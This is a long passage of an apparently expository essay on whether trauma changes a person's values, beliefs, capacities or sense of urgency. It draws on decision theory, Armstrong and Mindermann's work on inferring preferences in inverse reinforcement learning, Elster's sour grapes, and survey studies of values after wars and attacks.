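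Making an act easier can also remove what a person values in it. A mountaineer with damaged lungs who turns down a cable car ride to the summit may love climbing as much as ever.

### When nothing pleases her any more

Friends can't remove numbness, even for an evening. Suppose they visit, and the woman feels nothing and doesn't want them to come again. One can say either that she no longer values their company or that she still values it but has lost the ability to experience it.

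Liking something, wanting it and judging it good usually go together, but one can be present without the others. When a person visits friends, liking is the pleasure she takes in the visit while it lasts, wanting is what motivates her to go, and judging it good is her considered opinion that such visits are worthwhile. Liking and wanting seem to depend on partly different brain systems. Huys and colleagues cite work that connects liking with the brain's opioids, and dopamine more with wanting. A person may therefore enjoy a visit she would never have sought, or keep seeking visits that give her no pleasure.

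On the view that she has lost a value, valuing company for its own sake means being drawn to it and glad of it. If she no longer feels either, she has only an opinion about company. Many people agree that opera is great art but never want to hear any, and nobody would call opera one of their terminal values. Her indifference is real even though it has a medical cause, just as grief really did change the tastes of the man who read the letter.

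The other view compares numbness to deafness. A father who goes deaf can no longer enjoy his daughter's singing, but he may still value it, pay for her lessons and badly want to hear her again. On this view, pleasure is how people usually experience something valuable, and someone can lose that pleasure without ceasing to value the thing. The comparison works best for values that concern something other than the person's own feelings. A numb woman may lend money to a friend in trouble for the friend's sake, even though she feels no warmth as she does it.

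It works less well if she only ever wanted company because she enjoyed it, since she has then lost only a derived preference.

A thought experiment helps distinguish these possibilities. She could be offered two treatments, both certain to make her equally happy. The first would make her content alone for the rest of her life, and the second would let her delight in her friends again. If she values only happiness, she has no reason to prefer either. If she wants the second treatment for no reason beyond being with her friends, she still prefers company to solitude for its own sake, even though she currently feels nothing in it. However, she might just be saying what her former self would have said.

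The deafness view is convincing for someone who chooses her friends in this way. It is much less convincing for a woman who feels no pleasure in company, isn't drawn to it, doesn't think it good and doesn't mind whether she ever cares about it again. By the definition of a fundamental preference, she has lost her preference for company for as long as that state lasts. If treatment later restores it, that shows she could regain it, not that she had it throughout.

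### When an incapacity lasts

Losing a capacity can change what people do even after they recover it. Suppose the woman used to expect an evening with her friends to be worth 10, and they coax her out twenty times while she is numb. Each evening is worth 0 to her, so with a learning rate of 0.1, her expectation falls to 1.2. Then her feelings recover fully, and an evening would again be worth 10. But effort and risk each still count for 1 against going out, so she goes only if she expects more than 2. Because she expects 1.2, she stays in, and as long as she does, she can't find out that she would enjoy going.

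She only has an outdated belief about how the evening would feel, though to her friends she now looks like someone who has stopped caring. By the same rule, one good evening would raise her expectation to 2.1, just enough for her to go again of her own accord. If she had stayed at home while she was numb, she would still expect 10, because the model updates a person's expectation about an action only when they take it. Real people presumably also forget, so this is not a reason to leave them alone while they are numb.

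A long loss of capacity may also change what a person values. Consider a woman whose panic keeps her at home for ten years. At first she misses her friends and hates being stuck inside. Later she finds it easier not to think about them, and fills her evenings with work and a garden. When a therapist cures the panic, she has no wish to call anyone. A few pleasant evenings with her old friends don't change her mind, and she would refuse a treatment that made her want their company again. She has lost a terminal value, although the trouble began with a capacity. She would have accepted an offer from her friends to visit in the first year, but she declines one in the tenth. Both answers can be accurate, because what she values changed in between.

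## Why choices alone cannot show which of the four has changed

The woman's friends could record every invitation she accepts or refuses and still be unable to tell from the record which of the four changes has happened, because different combinations of values, beliefs and capacities can produce exactly the same choices. Decision theorists face this identification problem when they try to tell beliefs from values, and artificial intelligence researchers have found a similar problem in telling values from capacities.

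### Beliefs and values

In the calculation that keeps her at home, the danger reduces the value of an evening out by 12. That 12 could come from a believed risk of 0.12 with harm weighted at 100, or from a believed risk of 0.01 with harm weighted at 1,200. Her other choices about the same walk don't show which is right. If a taxi halves the risk, for instance, taking it is worth 6 to her in either case.

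Economists usually try to isolate a belief by having people bet on it. Suppose someone offers the woman a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she comes to harm on the way home. If she believes the risk is 0.12, the ticket is worth 12 dollars to her, and if she believes it is 0.01, the ticket is worth one dollar. But the method works only if a dollar is worth as much to her after an attack as after a safe walk. If an attack would leave her unable to work, and a dollar would be worth 13.5 times as much to her as a result, she would pay 12 dollars for the ticket even if she believed the risk was 0.01.

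Utility is state-dependent when the value of something to a person depends on how the world turns out. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Jean Baccelli (2015) illustrates this with Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, so a decision theorist lets him bet on the outcome. If she lives, x dollars will be worth x to him. The chances his bets seem to imply depend on how he would react to her death.

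| His reaction to her death | Value of x dollars to him then | What his bets seem to show |
|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | Contradictory beliefs |
| He renounces worldly things | −x | That an impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Nothing matters to him any more | The same for every x | That she is certain to live |
| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | That she is twice as likely to live as to die, when he thinks the chances are even |

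The cautious husband's choices become inconsistent when the stakes change. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving, and he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of 100 dollars, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the other bet. For a prize of 9 dollars, the bets are worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so he bets on her death. A decision theorist who sees him switch knows that the method has failed.

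The last two husbands give no such warning, because their choices satisfy every axiom of the standard theory, which the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Yet anyone who infers their beliefs from their bets will get those beliefs wrong. Similarly, a survivor who would be too numb to care about money after a second attack might bet as if she were sure there would not be one.

*A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* proposes a condition that would reveal some of these cases. If a sum is halfway in value between two others when a person bets on one event, it should also be halfway when she bets on another. For the cautious husband, the sum halfway in value between 0 and 100 dollars is 50 dollars if his wife lives but 25 dollars if she dies, so he violates the condition. The husband who enjoys everything half as much satisfies it, because halving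 every value doesn't change which sum is halfway.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how general the problem is. Take any probabilities p and utilities u that fit someone's choices, and pick any other probabilities q, as long as none of them is zero. Now multiply the utility of each outcome by p/q. The result fits the choices equally well, because

q × (p/q × u) = p × u.

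For example, suppose the woman believes the risk is 0.01 instead of 0.12. If she also values a safe evening at 8 instead of 9, and a harmful one at −1,092 instead of −91, going out still scores 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 1,092 = −3.

### What it takes to separate them

Savage knew about the problem and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". In the proposal that Baccelli examines most closely, the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler would ask Mr Smith to compare outcomes such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" and "100 dollars and the operation has failed", and lotteries that give these outcomes with stated probabilities. Because the question fixes the probabilities, his own beliefs don't affect his answers, which reveal only his utilities. If his answers and his real bets rank sums of money the same way for each result of the operation, the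 theorist can divide his utilities out of the bets, which leaves his beliefs.

Mr Smith cannot make these choices, because nobody can offer him a choice between a world in which his wife has survived and one in which she has died. He can only say which he would prefer. In his 2015 paper, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs evidence of this kind, beyond choices, at least when the person has no influence over the event in question. He qualified this in his 2019 paper, arguing that, under some further assumptions, choices can reveal beliefs even without such influence, and that some rivals of expected utility theory are less affected by the problem. He still thinks that, for those who want to rely on choices alone, the problem is more complex than people had thought and no less embarrassing.

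*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) describes a method that uses only choices people can really make. In its example, a man is paralysed by illness, and his wife may or may not expect him to recover. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery won't reveal what she expects. But suppose he enters a drug trial with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, and nobody tells her which he got. She can bet on which one it was, once with the bet valid only if he recovers and once with it valid only if he stays paralysed. Within each bet, a dollar has a single value to her, so that value no longer distorts the result.

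Suppose these bets show that she puts the probability that he got the drug at 0.8 if he recovers and at 0.4 if he doesn't. Overall it has to be 0.5. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

so r is 0.25. A fifth of that, 0.05, belongs to recovery on the placebo, which he had a 0.5 chance of receiving. She therefore thinks that he has a 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 chance of recovering without the drug.

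The method still needs three assumptions that no ordinary choice can test. Once she knows her husband's condition, she must not care which treatment he had. She must also think that a placebo does not change his chances, and she must believe the trial's stated odds. Tsakas compares these with the assumptions economists make when they use one variable to isolate the effect of another. The three assumptions are more plausible than the one they replace, which is that she values money equally whether or not her husband can walk.

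The method would be harder to use with a rare harm. Suppose the police patrol a random half of the city's streets tonight, and the woman thinks a patrol halves her risk. If she believes the risk without a patrol is 0.12, then, supposing she gets home safely, she should put the probability that her street had a patrol at 0.516. If she believes the risk is 0.01, she should put it at 0.501. Supposing she comes to harm, she should put it at one third in either case. Only one of her answers would therefore depend on which belief she held, and it would differ by only one and a half percentage points. Few people can judge probabilities that finely.

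### Values and capacities

Even a perfect method for finding out what the woman believes would leave open whether she stays at home because she doesn't want to go out or because she can't. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied a general form of this question for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things:

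- a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much she wants it;
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a full list of what she does in every situation.

The planner is everything between what she wants and what she does, including her reasoning, habits, panic and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are together compatible with her behaviour if the planner turns that reward function into her actual policy.

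Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose the woman stays home whenever her friends invite her out and says yes whenever they offer to visit. The first three pairs in the table are those Armstrong and Mindermann construct for any policy, and the last is what a sympathetic friend might say.

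| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants the opposite of what she does, and fails every time |
| Follows a fixed routine | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
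| Picks well, except that she panics at the front door | Positive for company, at home or outside | She wants to see her friends but can't go out |

All four predict that she will refuse the next invitation and accept the next visit.

The theorem also applies to changes over time. If her policy was different before the assault, some planner will turn her old reward function into her new policy, so one can always claim that her values stayed the same and only her capacities or beliefs changed. The second half of the theorem allows the opposite claim, that only her values changed, if her old planner can produce her new policy from some reward function.

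More observation doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can narrow down what a perfectly rational agent wants by watching it in many different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person does in every possible situation, and even then every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data and prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems that it should at least dispose of the woman who wants the opposite of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair, and argue as follows:

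1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by running the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each of the three odd pairs takes only a few extra lines of code once one has the policy. So all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function changes nothing about the behaviour and hardly lengthens the program. So every sensible account of a person has a twin, about equally simple, on which she wants the reverse.
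4. A sensible account has to specify a great deal that the policy leaves open, such as how strong each of her biases is. So it is probably more complex than the odd pairs.

Some of the steps are more secure than others. The second and third hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language in which they fail. The fourth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by observing that people disagree about what is rational, between cultures and even within one person's lifetime, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't settle what is rational. But the third step is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

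Looking for the simplest change, instead of the simplest description of the person, does not help either. Each of the four explanations of the woman's behaviour changes one thing about her, and it is hard to say why lowering the value of company from 10 to 0 should be a bigger change than raising the risk from 0.01 to 0.12.

In physics, it matters little which of two theories we use if they make identical predictions. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, and an engineer would get the same answer from either. Two accounts of what the woman wants may also make identical predictions, but friends who want to help her would act differently depending on which they accepted.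 A reader's comment on the post gives two more realistic cases. One could say that a man who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to but can't wake up without it. One could equally say that people who have never tried heroin really want it and abstain by mistake, since they would want it once they had tried it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers wants from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally. Observation alone can't supply them. People infer one another's wants every day and often agree, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

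### Which assumptions are modest

Three assumptions that hardly anyone would dispute rule out the three odd pairs: people don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, what they want makes some difference to what they do, and they want things like company and safety, not simply "to do whatever I do".

They don't settle the woman's case, though. Her behaviour also fits a rational woman who likes company at home and has come to dislike it everywhere else. To prefer the explanation that she panics, her friends have to assume that she would enjoy the same things about their company in a restaurant as she does in her kitchen. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about her values, which are what her friends were trying to find out.

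Many researchers assume that people usually choose what is better for them and that their mistakes are random. This assumption is stronger than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes of the same kind mislead anyone who relies on it. Suppose panic keeps the woman at home on nine evenings in ten, although going out is worth 8 more to her than staying in. An observer might use the formula for choice probabilities in which β measures how closely choices follow expectations, with β set to 1. The observer would then calculate that going out is worth 2.2 less to her than staying in, and would mistake her panic for a preference for staying at home.

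Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help when the decision alone is ambiguous. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call.

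Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see whether she uses the cards or Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But they would need to know which part of the procedure stands for "I will win", and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled. Similarly, a racing heart at the front door is good evidence that the woman is panicking only if we already accept that it goes with fear in that situation rather than, say, excitement.

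Whether her own account helps depends on what counts as behaviour. Baccelli discusses choices among bets and similar options, so what a person tells us is additional evidence and may be just what we need. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person does, including talking. Someone who wants the opposite of everything she does may also say the opposite of what she means. To learn from what she says, we have to assume that she knows her own mind and is trying to tell us the truth. This is usually one of the safest assumptions we can make, and it is much safer than assuming that her actions show what she wants.

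### Sour grapes

It is least safe to trust what someone says about her wants when she has lost the thing she wanted. A surgeon whose injured hand has ended her career might say that she never wanted that career. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, calls a preference adaptive when people have formed it this way, by adjusting what they want to what they can have. Elster finds the judgement about the grapes suspect because it was caused by the fox's conviction that he won't get any.

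The surgeon's choices don't help us tell what has happened to her, because nobody is offering her a surgeon's post. She may have come to believe, falsely, that the work was mostly paperwork and sleepless nights, in which case her belief has changed and her values may be intact. She may remember the work accurately and no longer care for it, which could be a change in a fundamental preference, like that of the man whose letter put him off parties. Or she may want the career as much as ever and deny it because admitting it is painful.

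Her statement also combines two claims, that she doesn't want the career now and that she never did. The first may be true even if the second is false. Her years of training are evidence that she once wanted the career, although she might have trained to please her parents.

Hill (2007), in *Three analyses of sour grapes*, compares rival models of adaptive preferences and finds that existing theories of preference change don't account for them well. Hill thinks the difficulty is in relating decisions that people make in different situations. The surgeon chose to operate while she could, and since her injury she has chosen among other jobs. These choices don't conflict, so they show a change in her preferences only if we assume something about how she would have chosen before the injury if surgery had been impossible.

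Giving her back the option would not settle the question. Suppose an operation restores her hand and she returns to surgery at once. She may have wanted to operate all along, or her tastes may have adapted again to what is possible. Her return would be better evidence that she had wanted to all along if she had sought out the operation herself while she still thought it would probably fail, because a woman with no wish to operate would have had little reason to take the trouble.

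Elster was mainly concerned with the version of utilitarianism that tells us to satisfy people's desires. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he never gets the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that if people's desires adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so the theory could not tell us what to do. He also finds it implausible that satisfying an adaptive preference is good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

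Some philosophers hold that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on, and that the test is how the person herself appraises them. If the surgeon understands how she came to prefer teaching and is glad that she did, her preference passes this test, even though it resulted from an injury. This view needs an account of proper reflection, because people can reflect on an irrational preference and still endorse it, and nobody can reflect with full knowledge of every life she might have led. The surgeon's endorsement is also more testimony, which may itself have adapted to what she can have. It gives her friends a good reason to support her as a teacher, but it doesn't show whether she has stopped wanting to operate, never wanted to, or still wants to, because she could give it sincerely in any of these cases.

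## What surveys of values before and after trauma show

The surgeon was asked how much she valued operating only after she could no longer do it, so there is no earlier answer to compare. Researchers sometimes have earlier answers because they happened to survey a group's values before a war or an attack. They can then survey the same people, or similar ones, again afterward.

Most of these studies use questionnaires by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who had earlier mapped Rokeach's values with Bilsky. He sorts values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for the people one deals with often, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Schwartz arranges the types in a circle, where neighbouring types, such as security and conformity, tend to lead to the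 same choices and opposite types, such as security and stimulation, tend to lead to opposite ones.

### What an importance rating records

In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In a second questionnaire, they read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them. *Terror threat perception and its consequences in contemporary Britain* (Goodwin, Wilson and Gaines, 2005) used a version with 21 portraits and six possible answers, from "not at all like me" to "very much like me".

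Like Rokeach's questionnaire, neither of these records why a value matters to someone. After the assault, the woman might raise her rating of security from 5 to 7 because she thinks the streets are more dangerous, because she is less safe than before, or because she minds harm more. One of the portraits describes somebody who avoids anything that might endanger their safety, and if panic keeps the woman from leaving her house, she may well say that this person is very much like her.

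A rating of 0, which means "not important", would best indicate a lost terminal value, but published averages don't show how many people gave that rating. The average falls by 0.25 whether 30 people out of 600 lower their rating of a value by five points each or all 600 lower theirs by a quarter of a point.

Some people give high numbers to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average from her ratings before comparing them. This adjustment, called centring, has a side effect. Suppose the woman rates four values and changes only her rating of security.

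| | Rating before | Rating after | Centred before | Centred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Security | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Tradition | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Stimulation | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2.5 |

A respondent's centred score for benevolence can fall by half a point even though she rates benevolence exactly as she did before. When a study reports both a rise in security and a fall in concern for others, only the rating for security may have changed.

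A group's average can also stay the same while individuals change. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, distinguishes a change in the average from a change in how members rank relative to one another, which happens when a value becomes more important to some people and less important to others. Only a study that questions the same people twice can detect a change in rank.

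### When security rises and falls back

*Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared matched groups of Finnish school pupils and university students from before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Among the 419 pupils, those who answered the day after the attacks rated security higher than those who answered before the attacks. Ratings in two later groups were close to the pre-attack level. The 222 university students showed a similar rise and fall. Stimulation, the value opposite security, was lower among the pupils after the attacks.

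Bardi and colleagues think that people adapted to a threat and stopped adapting once it had passed. If so, safety became more urgent while their utility function stayed fixed, as when the woman's safety drops from 10 to 2 and later recovers. This explains the change better than a new terminal value, which people are unlikely to acquire overnight and lose within weeks. A brief reweighting would also fit, as would a brief belief that Finland might be the next target.

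Researchers need to ask about risk as well as values to distinguish a change in beliefs from the other kinds of change. Goodwin and colleagues asked 100 employees of the British Library to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how probable a terrorist attack on Britain was, and how likely it was to threaten them or their families. They asked only once, so they couldn't measure changes. If researchers asked people the same questions before and after an attack, they could see whether security becomes more important only to those who now expect more danger.

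The Finnish pupils were far from New York, and the attacks may have affected their ratings simply by being on their minds. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* that an event can activate values linked to it in memory, even ones the person doesn't usually consider important. Someone who fills in a questionnaire straight afterwards will probably rate those values higher than usual. In Dietrich and List's terms, the event changes which properties motivate her, but her weighing of them can stay the same.

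*Changing prosocial values following an existential threat* (2019) reports an experiment that supports this possibility. People's ratings of benevolence rose after they were reminded of their own mortality, although the reminder put nobody in danger. The experiment had only 54 participants, and the accompanying field study found no such rise among 105 Israelis who had lived through a large military operation. In both studies, the importance of universalism changed differently for people on the political left and right, so a shared threat need not move everybody's values in the same direction.

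Polish data from the pandemic also suggest that urgency isn't the whole explanation. In *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, Bojanowska and colleagues found that Polish adults rated security higher two weeks into the first lockdown, but that this increase had already shrunk by the fourth week, while the virus was still spreading. If security had become more important only because people had less of it, the ratings should have stayed high until people were safer. People may have got used to the danger, or decided that it was smaller than they had feared.

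### When the change lasts

In *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time*, Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues (2013) followed 39 Israelis aged about 13 whose home region was under rocket fire during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah. Twelve days into the war, the adolescents left for a four-week summer camp in Detroit that had been planned before the fighting began. They returned home shortly after the ceasefire. The researchers combined security, tradition and power into a single score for "anxiety-based" values, meaning those that help people cope with threat.

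| | 24 July, during the war | 5 August, during the war | 21 August, a week after the ceasefire | 27 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.60 | 4.05 |
| Girls | 3.22 | 3.38 | 3.61 | 3.76 |

Daniel and colleagues report effect sizes of 1.49 for boys and 1.35 for girls. An effect size of 1 means that the average moved by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. The reported effects are very large partly because the change was divided by the spread in July, when scores were closer together than in September. Dividing by the average of the July and September spreads gives effects of about 1.05 and 0.91, which are still large.

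The timing is odd if danger was the cause. Boys' scores rose by 0.19 during the war and the week after it, and by 0.45 in the next five weeks, when the rockets had stopped. The boys may still have felt unsafe, or the war may have had a delayed effect on their values. They had also just come home from a month abroad and gone back to school. Eight of the 39 adolescents missed the last questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their answers statistically. The study had no comparison group of similar adolescents who went to camp in a peaceful summer. It also had no questionnaire from before the war, so nobody knows whether the September scores were higher than the adolescents' normal ones. The study makes a passing reaction of a few days unlikely but can't exclude any of the four explanations.

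For *Value changes during war* (2025), Mizrahi, Roziner and Tartakovsky surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and again eight months later. By the second survey, the security of society and power over other people had become more important to the participants, while achievement and the freedom to determine their own actions had become less important.

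The same people answered both times, so differences between samples can't explain the results. But the results don't show that anyone gained or lost a terminal value. Israel was still at war during the second round, so urgency alone could have kept ratings of security high for eight months. Beliefs about the danger also hadn't had a chance to return to normal. A third round after some years of peace would be more informative, though even then a high rating might reflect a lasting belief that such an attack can happen again.

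The results for different kinds of threat fit the idea of urgency fairly well. People who perceived more danger to those close to them lowered their ratings of personal security more. Someone whose brother is at the front, for example, may care less about her own safety because he is now in more danger than she is. This drop would be strange if war simply made everyone value their own safety more.

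The fall in achievement is harder to interpret. Daniel and colleagues cite Schwartz and Bardi, who argue that people adapt to their circumstances by caring less about values they can't attain. If the war interrupted a young man's studies, he might rate achievement lower for this reason. But under the same theory, people care more about security when they can't attain it. A theory with opposite rules for achievement and security can fit most results, so it gains little support from any of them.

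### How much values change anyway

People's ratings of their values also change without trauma. Bardi and colleagues report that when little has happened in people's lives, their ratings correlate at about 0.90 over a month and about 0.60 over two years. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank relative to the others.

Some of this is noise, which can look like a finding. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, for every value, people who had rated it higher before the war changed less on it. Strongly held values may resist change, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Someone who gives an unusually high rating has often rated the value higher than she would on most days, so her next rating tends to be lower.

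Suppose the ratings have the same spread both times and correlate at 0.7, and the war raises everyone's rating by 0.3 points. People who began one point above the average will end, on average, 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 point above the old average, so they seem not to have changed. People who began one point below it will end, on average, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points below it, so they seem to have risen by 0.6 points, even though the war affected both groups equally.

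Regression to the mean can't explain the average rise itself, because Mizrahi and colleagues didn't select people for their scores. If a clinic had chosen patients for a study because they rated friendship unusually low, their ratings would tend to rise whether or not anything had happened to them.

*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), the largest summary of the evidence, is a meta-analysis of 35 studies of events such as war, emigration, education and economic crisis. It groups Schwartz's values into four clusters, including conservation, which contains security, tradition and conformity. War and terrorism had an effect of 0.94 on conservation, the largest effect in the analysis.

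There are several reasons not to rely on that figure. It comes from three samples, and Pop and David's list includes the studies of the Finnish pupils and the 39 Israeli adolescents, so it probably repeats evidence already described here. (They also report its standard error as 5.847, which they attribute to small samples and mixed ages. This looks like a mistake, because the same number appears in the test statistic column and the variance they give implies a standard error of about 0.16.) The passage of time alone had an effect of 0.46 on the same cluster, about half as large.

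The averages across all events are positive for each of the four clusters, between 0.30 and 0.40, although Schwartz's theory predicts that opposing clusters should move in opposite directions. Pop and David set out to find whether values change, without predicting the direction. If they counted both falls and rises as positive numbers, random fluctuation would also produce a positive average, and the figures would be weak evidence about whether war makes people care more about security.

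By contrast, Muschalla and Brähler (2024), in *Life values in different age groups before and after global health crisis*, found very little change. They compared representative samples of 2,412 Germans in 2018 and 2,499 in 2022. Achievement and benevolence were slightly lower after the pandemic, and hedonism and self-direction slightly higher. Survey year accounted for less than 0.4% of the variation in any value, a difference of at most about 0.13 standard deviations. Age group accounted for up to 11%.

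The samples are large enough to rule out a big shift in the averages that was still present in 2022. A rise in the importance people gave to security that came and went in 2020 would not show up. Since the two samples contained different people, many Germans could also have changed their values in opposite directions without affecting the averages. Most Germans had not been through anything like an assault, so the result describes a population under strain, not trauma survivors.

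Most of these studies lack a comparison group that didn't go through the event, and such a group is hard to find in a national war. An alternative is to compare people who feel more and less threatened, but how threatened people feel may itself depend on their values. In Goodwin and colleagues' survey, employees who cared more about benevolence thought an attack was more likely to affect their families, with a correlation of 0.31.

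Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2019) combined 122 studies that had followed a total of 98,436 people through good and bad events. Self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery tended to improve after both kinds of event. In most of the studies that had a control group, however, people who had been through the event did not differ significantly from people who hadn't. The studies measured aspects of wellbeing rather than values, but a study of values without a control group could also mistake change that would have happened anyway for an effect of the event.

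### When the scale changes

So far, a rating of 6 has been assumed to mean the same thing before and after a trauma. It may not. A change in how someone uses or understands the terms of a questionnaire is called response shift. The idea became prominent in research on illness, where seriously ill people often rate their quality of life surprisingly high. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (not the Schwartz of the value questionnaires) divided it into three parts:

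- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. Before the assault the woman gave friendship a 6. Now that she knows what it is like for something to matter desperately, she gives it a 4, though she cares about her friends as much as ever.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of a broad concept count. A patient may rate her quality of life as good because family now counts for more in her judgement and mobility for less.
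- Reconceptualisation is a change in what the concept means to her. "Security" may once have meant a steady job and now mean a locked door.

Recalibration, reprioritisation and reconceptualisation can each hide a change in health in a survey of quality of life. In a survey of values, researchers are looking for reprioritisation among the values, and the other two make it harder to detect. But reprioritisation within a single value can still mislead them. Schwartz's value of security covers the safety of society, of relationships and of the self, so a person's overall rating of security can rise because she is now thinking mainly of her own safety.

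Centring removes a recalibration that affects every rating equally. It doesn't help if the woman has a new standard only for friendship.

The "then-test" is one way to look for recalibration. After the event, researchers ask people to rate their earlier selves again by their present standard. Suppose the woman rated friendship 6 before the assault and rates it 4 now, but also gives her earlier self a 4 when she looks back. The drop from 6 to 4 in the ratings of her earlier self is recalibration. Her present rating is the same as her new rating of her earlier self, so she cares about friendship as much as she did.

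But she would give the same three numbers if she had stopped caring and forgotten that she ever cared. The test would classify the surgeon who says she never wanted her career as someone whose values had not changed. The then-test works only if people remember how they used to feel, which is a doubtful assumption after a trauma.

Frans Oort proposed a statistical method in 2005 that doesn't depend on memory. It treats the answer to each question as

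answer = a + b × (importance of the underlying value) + error

where a is the level at which people tend to answer that question and b is how strongly the answer depends on the value. If security has become more important to people, their answers to all the questions about security should rise in proportion to b. If the answer about national security rises by two points and the others hardly move, a rise in security as such can't explain it. In Oort's scheme, a change in a points to recalibration and a change in the size of b to reprioritisation. If a question stops depending on the value altogether, or begins to, that points to reconceptualisation.

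The method works only if people still understand some of the questions as they did before the trauma, and it can't prove which ones those are. If trauma changes people's standard for every question about security in the same way, the result looks exactly like a real change in how important security is to them. The method also usually needs a group of a few hundred people, so the woman's friends couldn't use it to work out what her 4 means.

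Daniel and colleagues had too few adolescents for a detailed model of this kind, so they made a rougher check. They mapped the ratings from each of the four dates to see whether the values kept the order that Schwartz's theory predicts. All the values did except hedonism, which was out of place on three dates, including the first. So there is no sign that the war changed what the values meant to the adolescents, though a map of broad groups of values from 39 people would not show a subtle change.

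### Growth as people remember it

Many survivors say that trauma changed their priorities for the better. In *Posttraumatic Growth*, Tedeschi and Calhoun (2004) define the term as positive change that comes from struggling with a severe crisis, including changed priorities. Researchers usually measure it with the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a list of 21 statements that people rate from 0 (not as a result of my crisis) to 5 (to a very great degree). One statement, quoted in *Posttraumatic Growth and Subjective Well-Being in Men and Women after Divorce*, is "My priorities in life have changed".

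To answer accurately, a person has to know her present priorities, remember her old ones, compare the two and work out whether the crisis caused the difference. She can make a mistake at any of these steps. Even an accurate answer doesn't show whether she has changed what she values for its own sake or only feels more urgency about what she already valued.

Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, compared people's reports of growth after trauma with measured changes. They surveyed American undergraduates twice, two months apart, about the things that are supposed to improve after trauma. Between the surveys, 122 of the students went through an event they described as traumatic. The growth these students reported was mostly unrelated to how much their survey answers had changed. Those who reported more growth had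 also become more distressed, which suggests that reporting growth can be a way of coping.

The study is strong evidence against taking such reports at face value, but weaker evidence that they contain no truth, because differences between scores on two questionnaires are noisy. If each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.85 and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, half of the variation in the differences is error. A true correlation of 0.3 between reported and real growth would then be measured as about 0.2.

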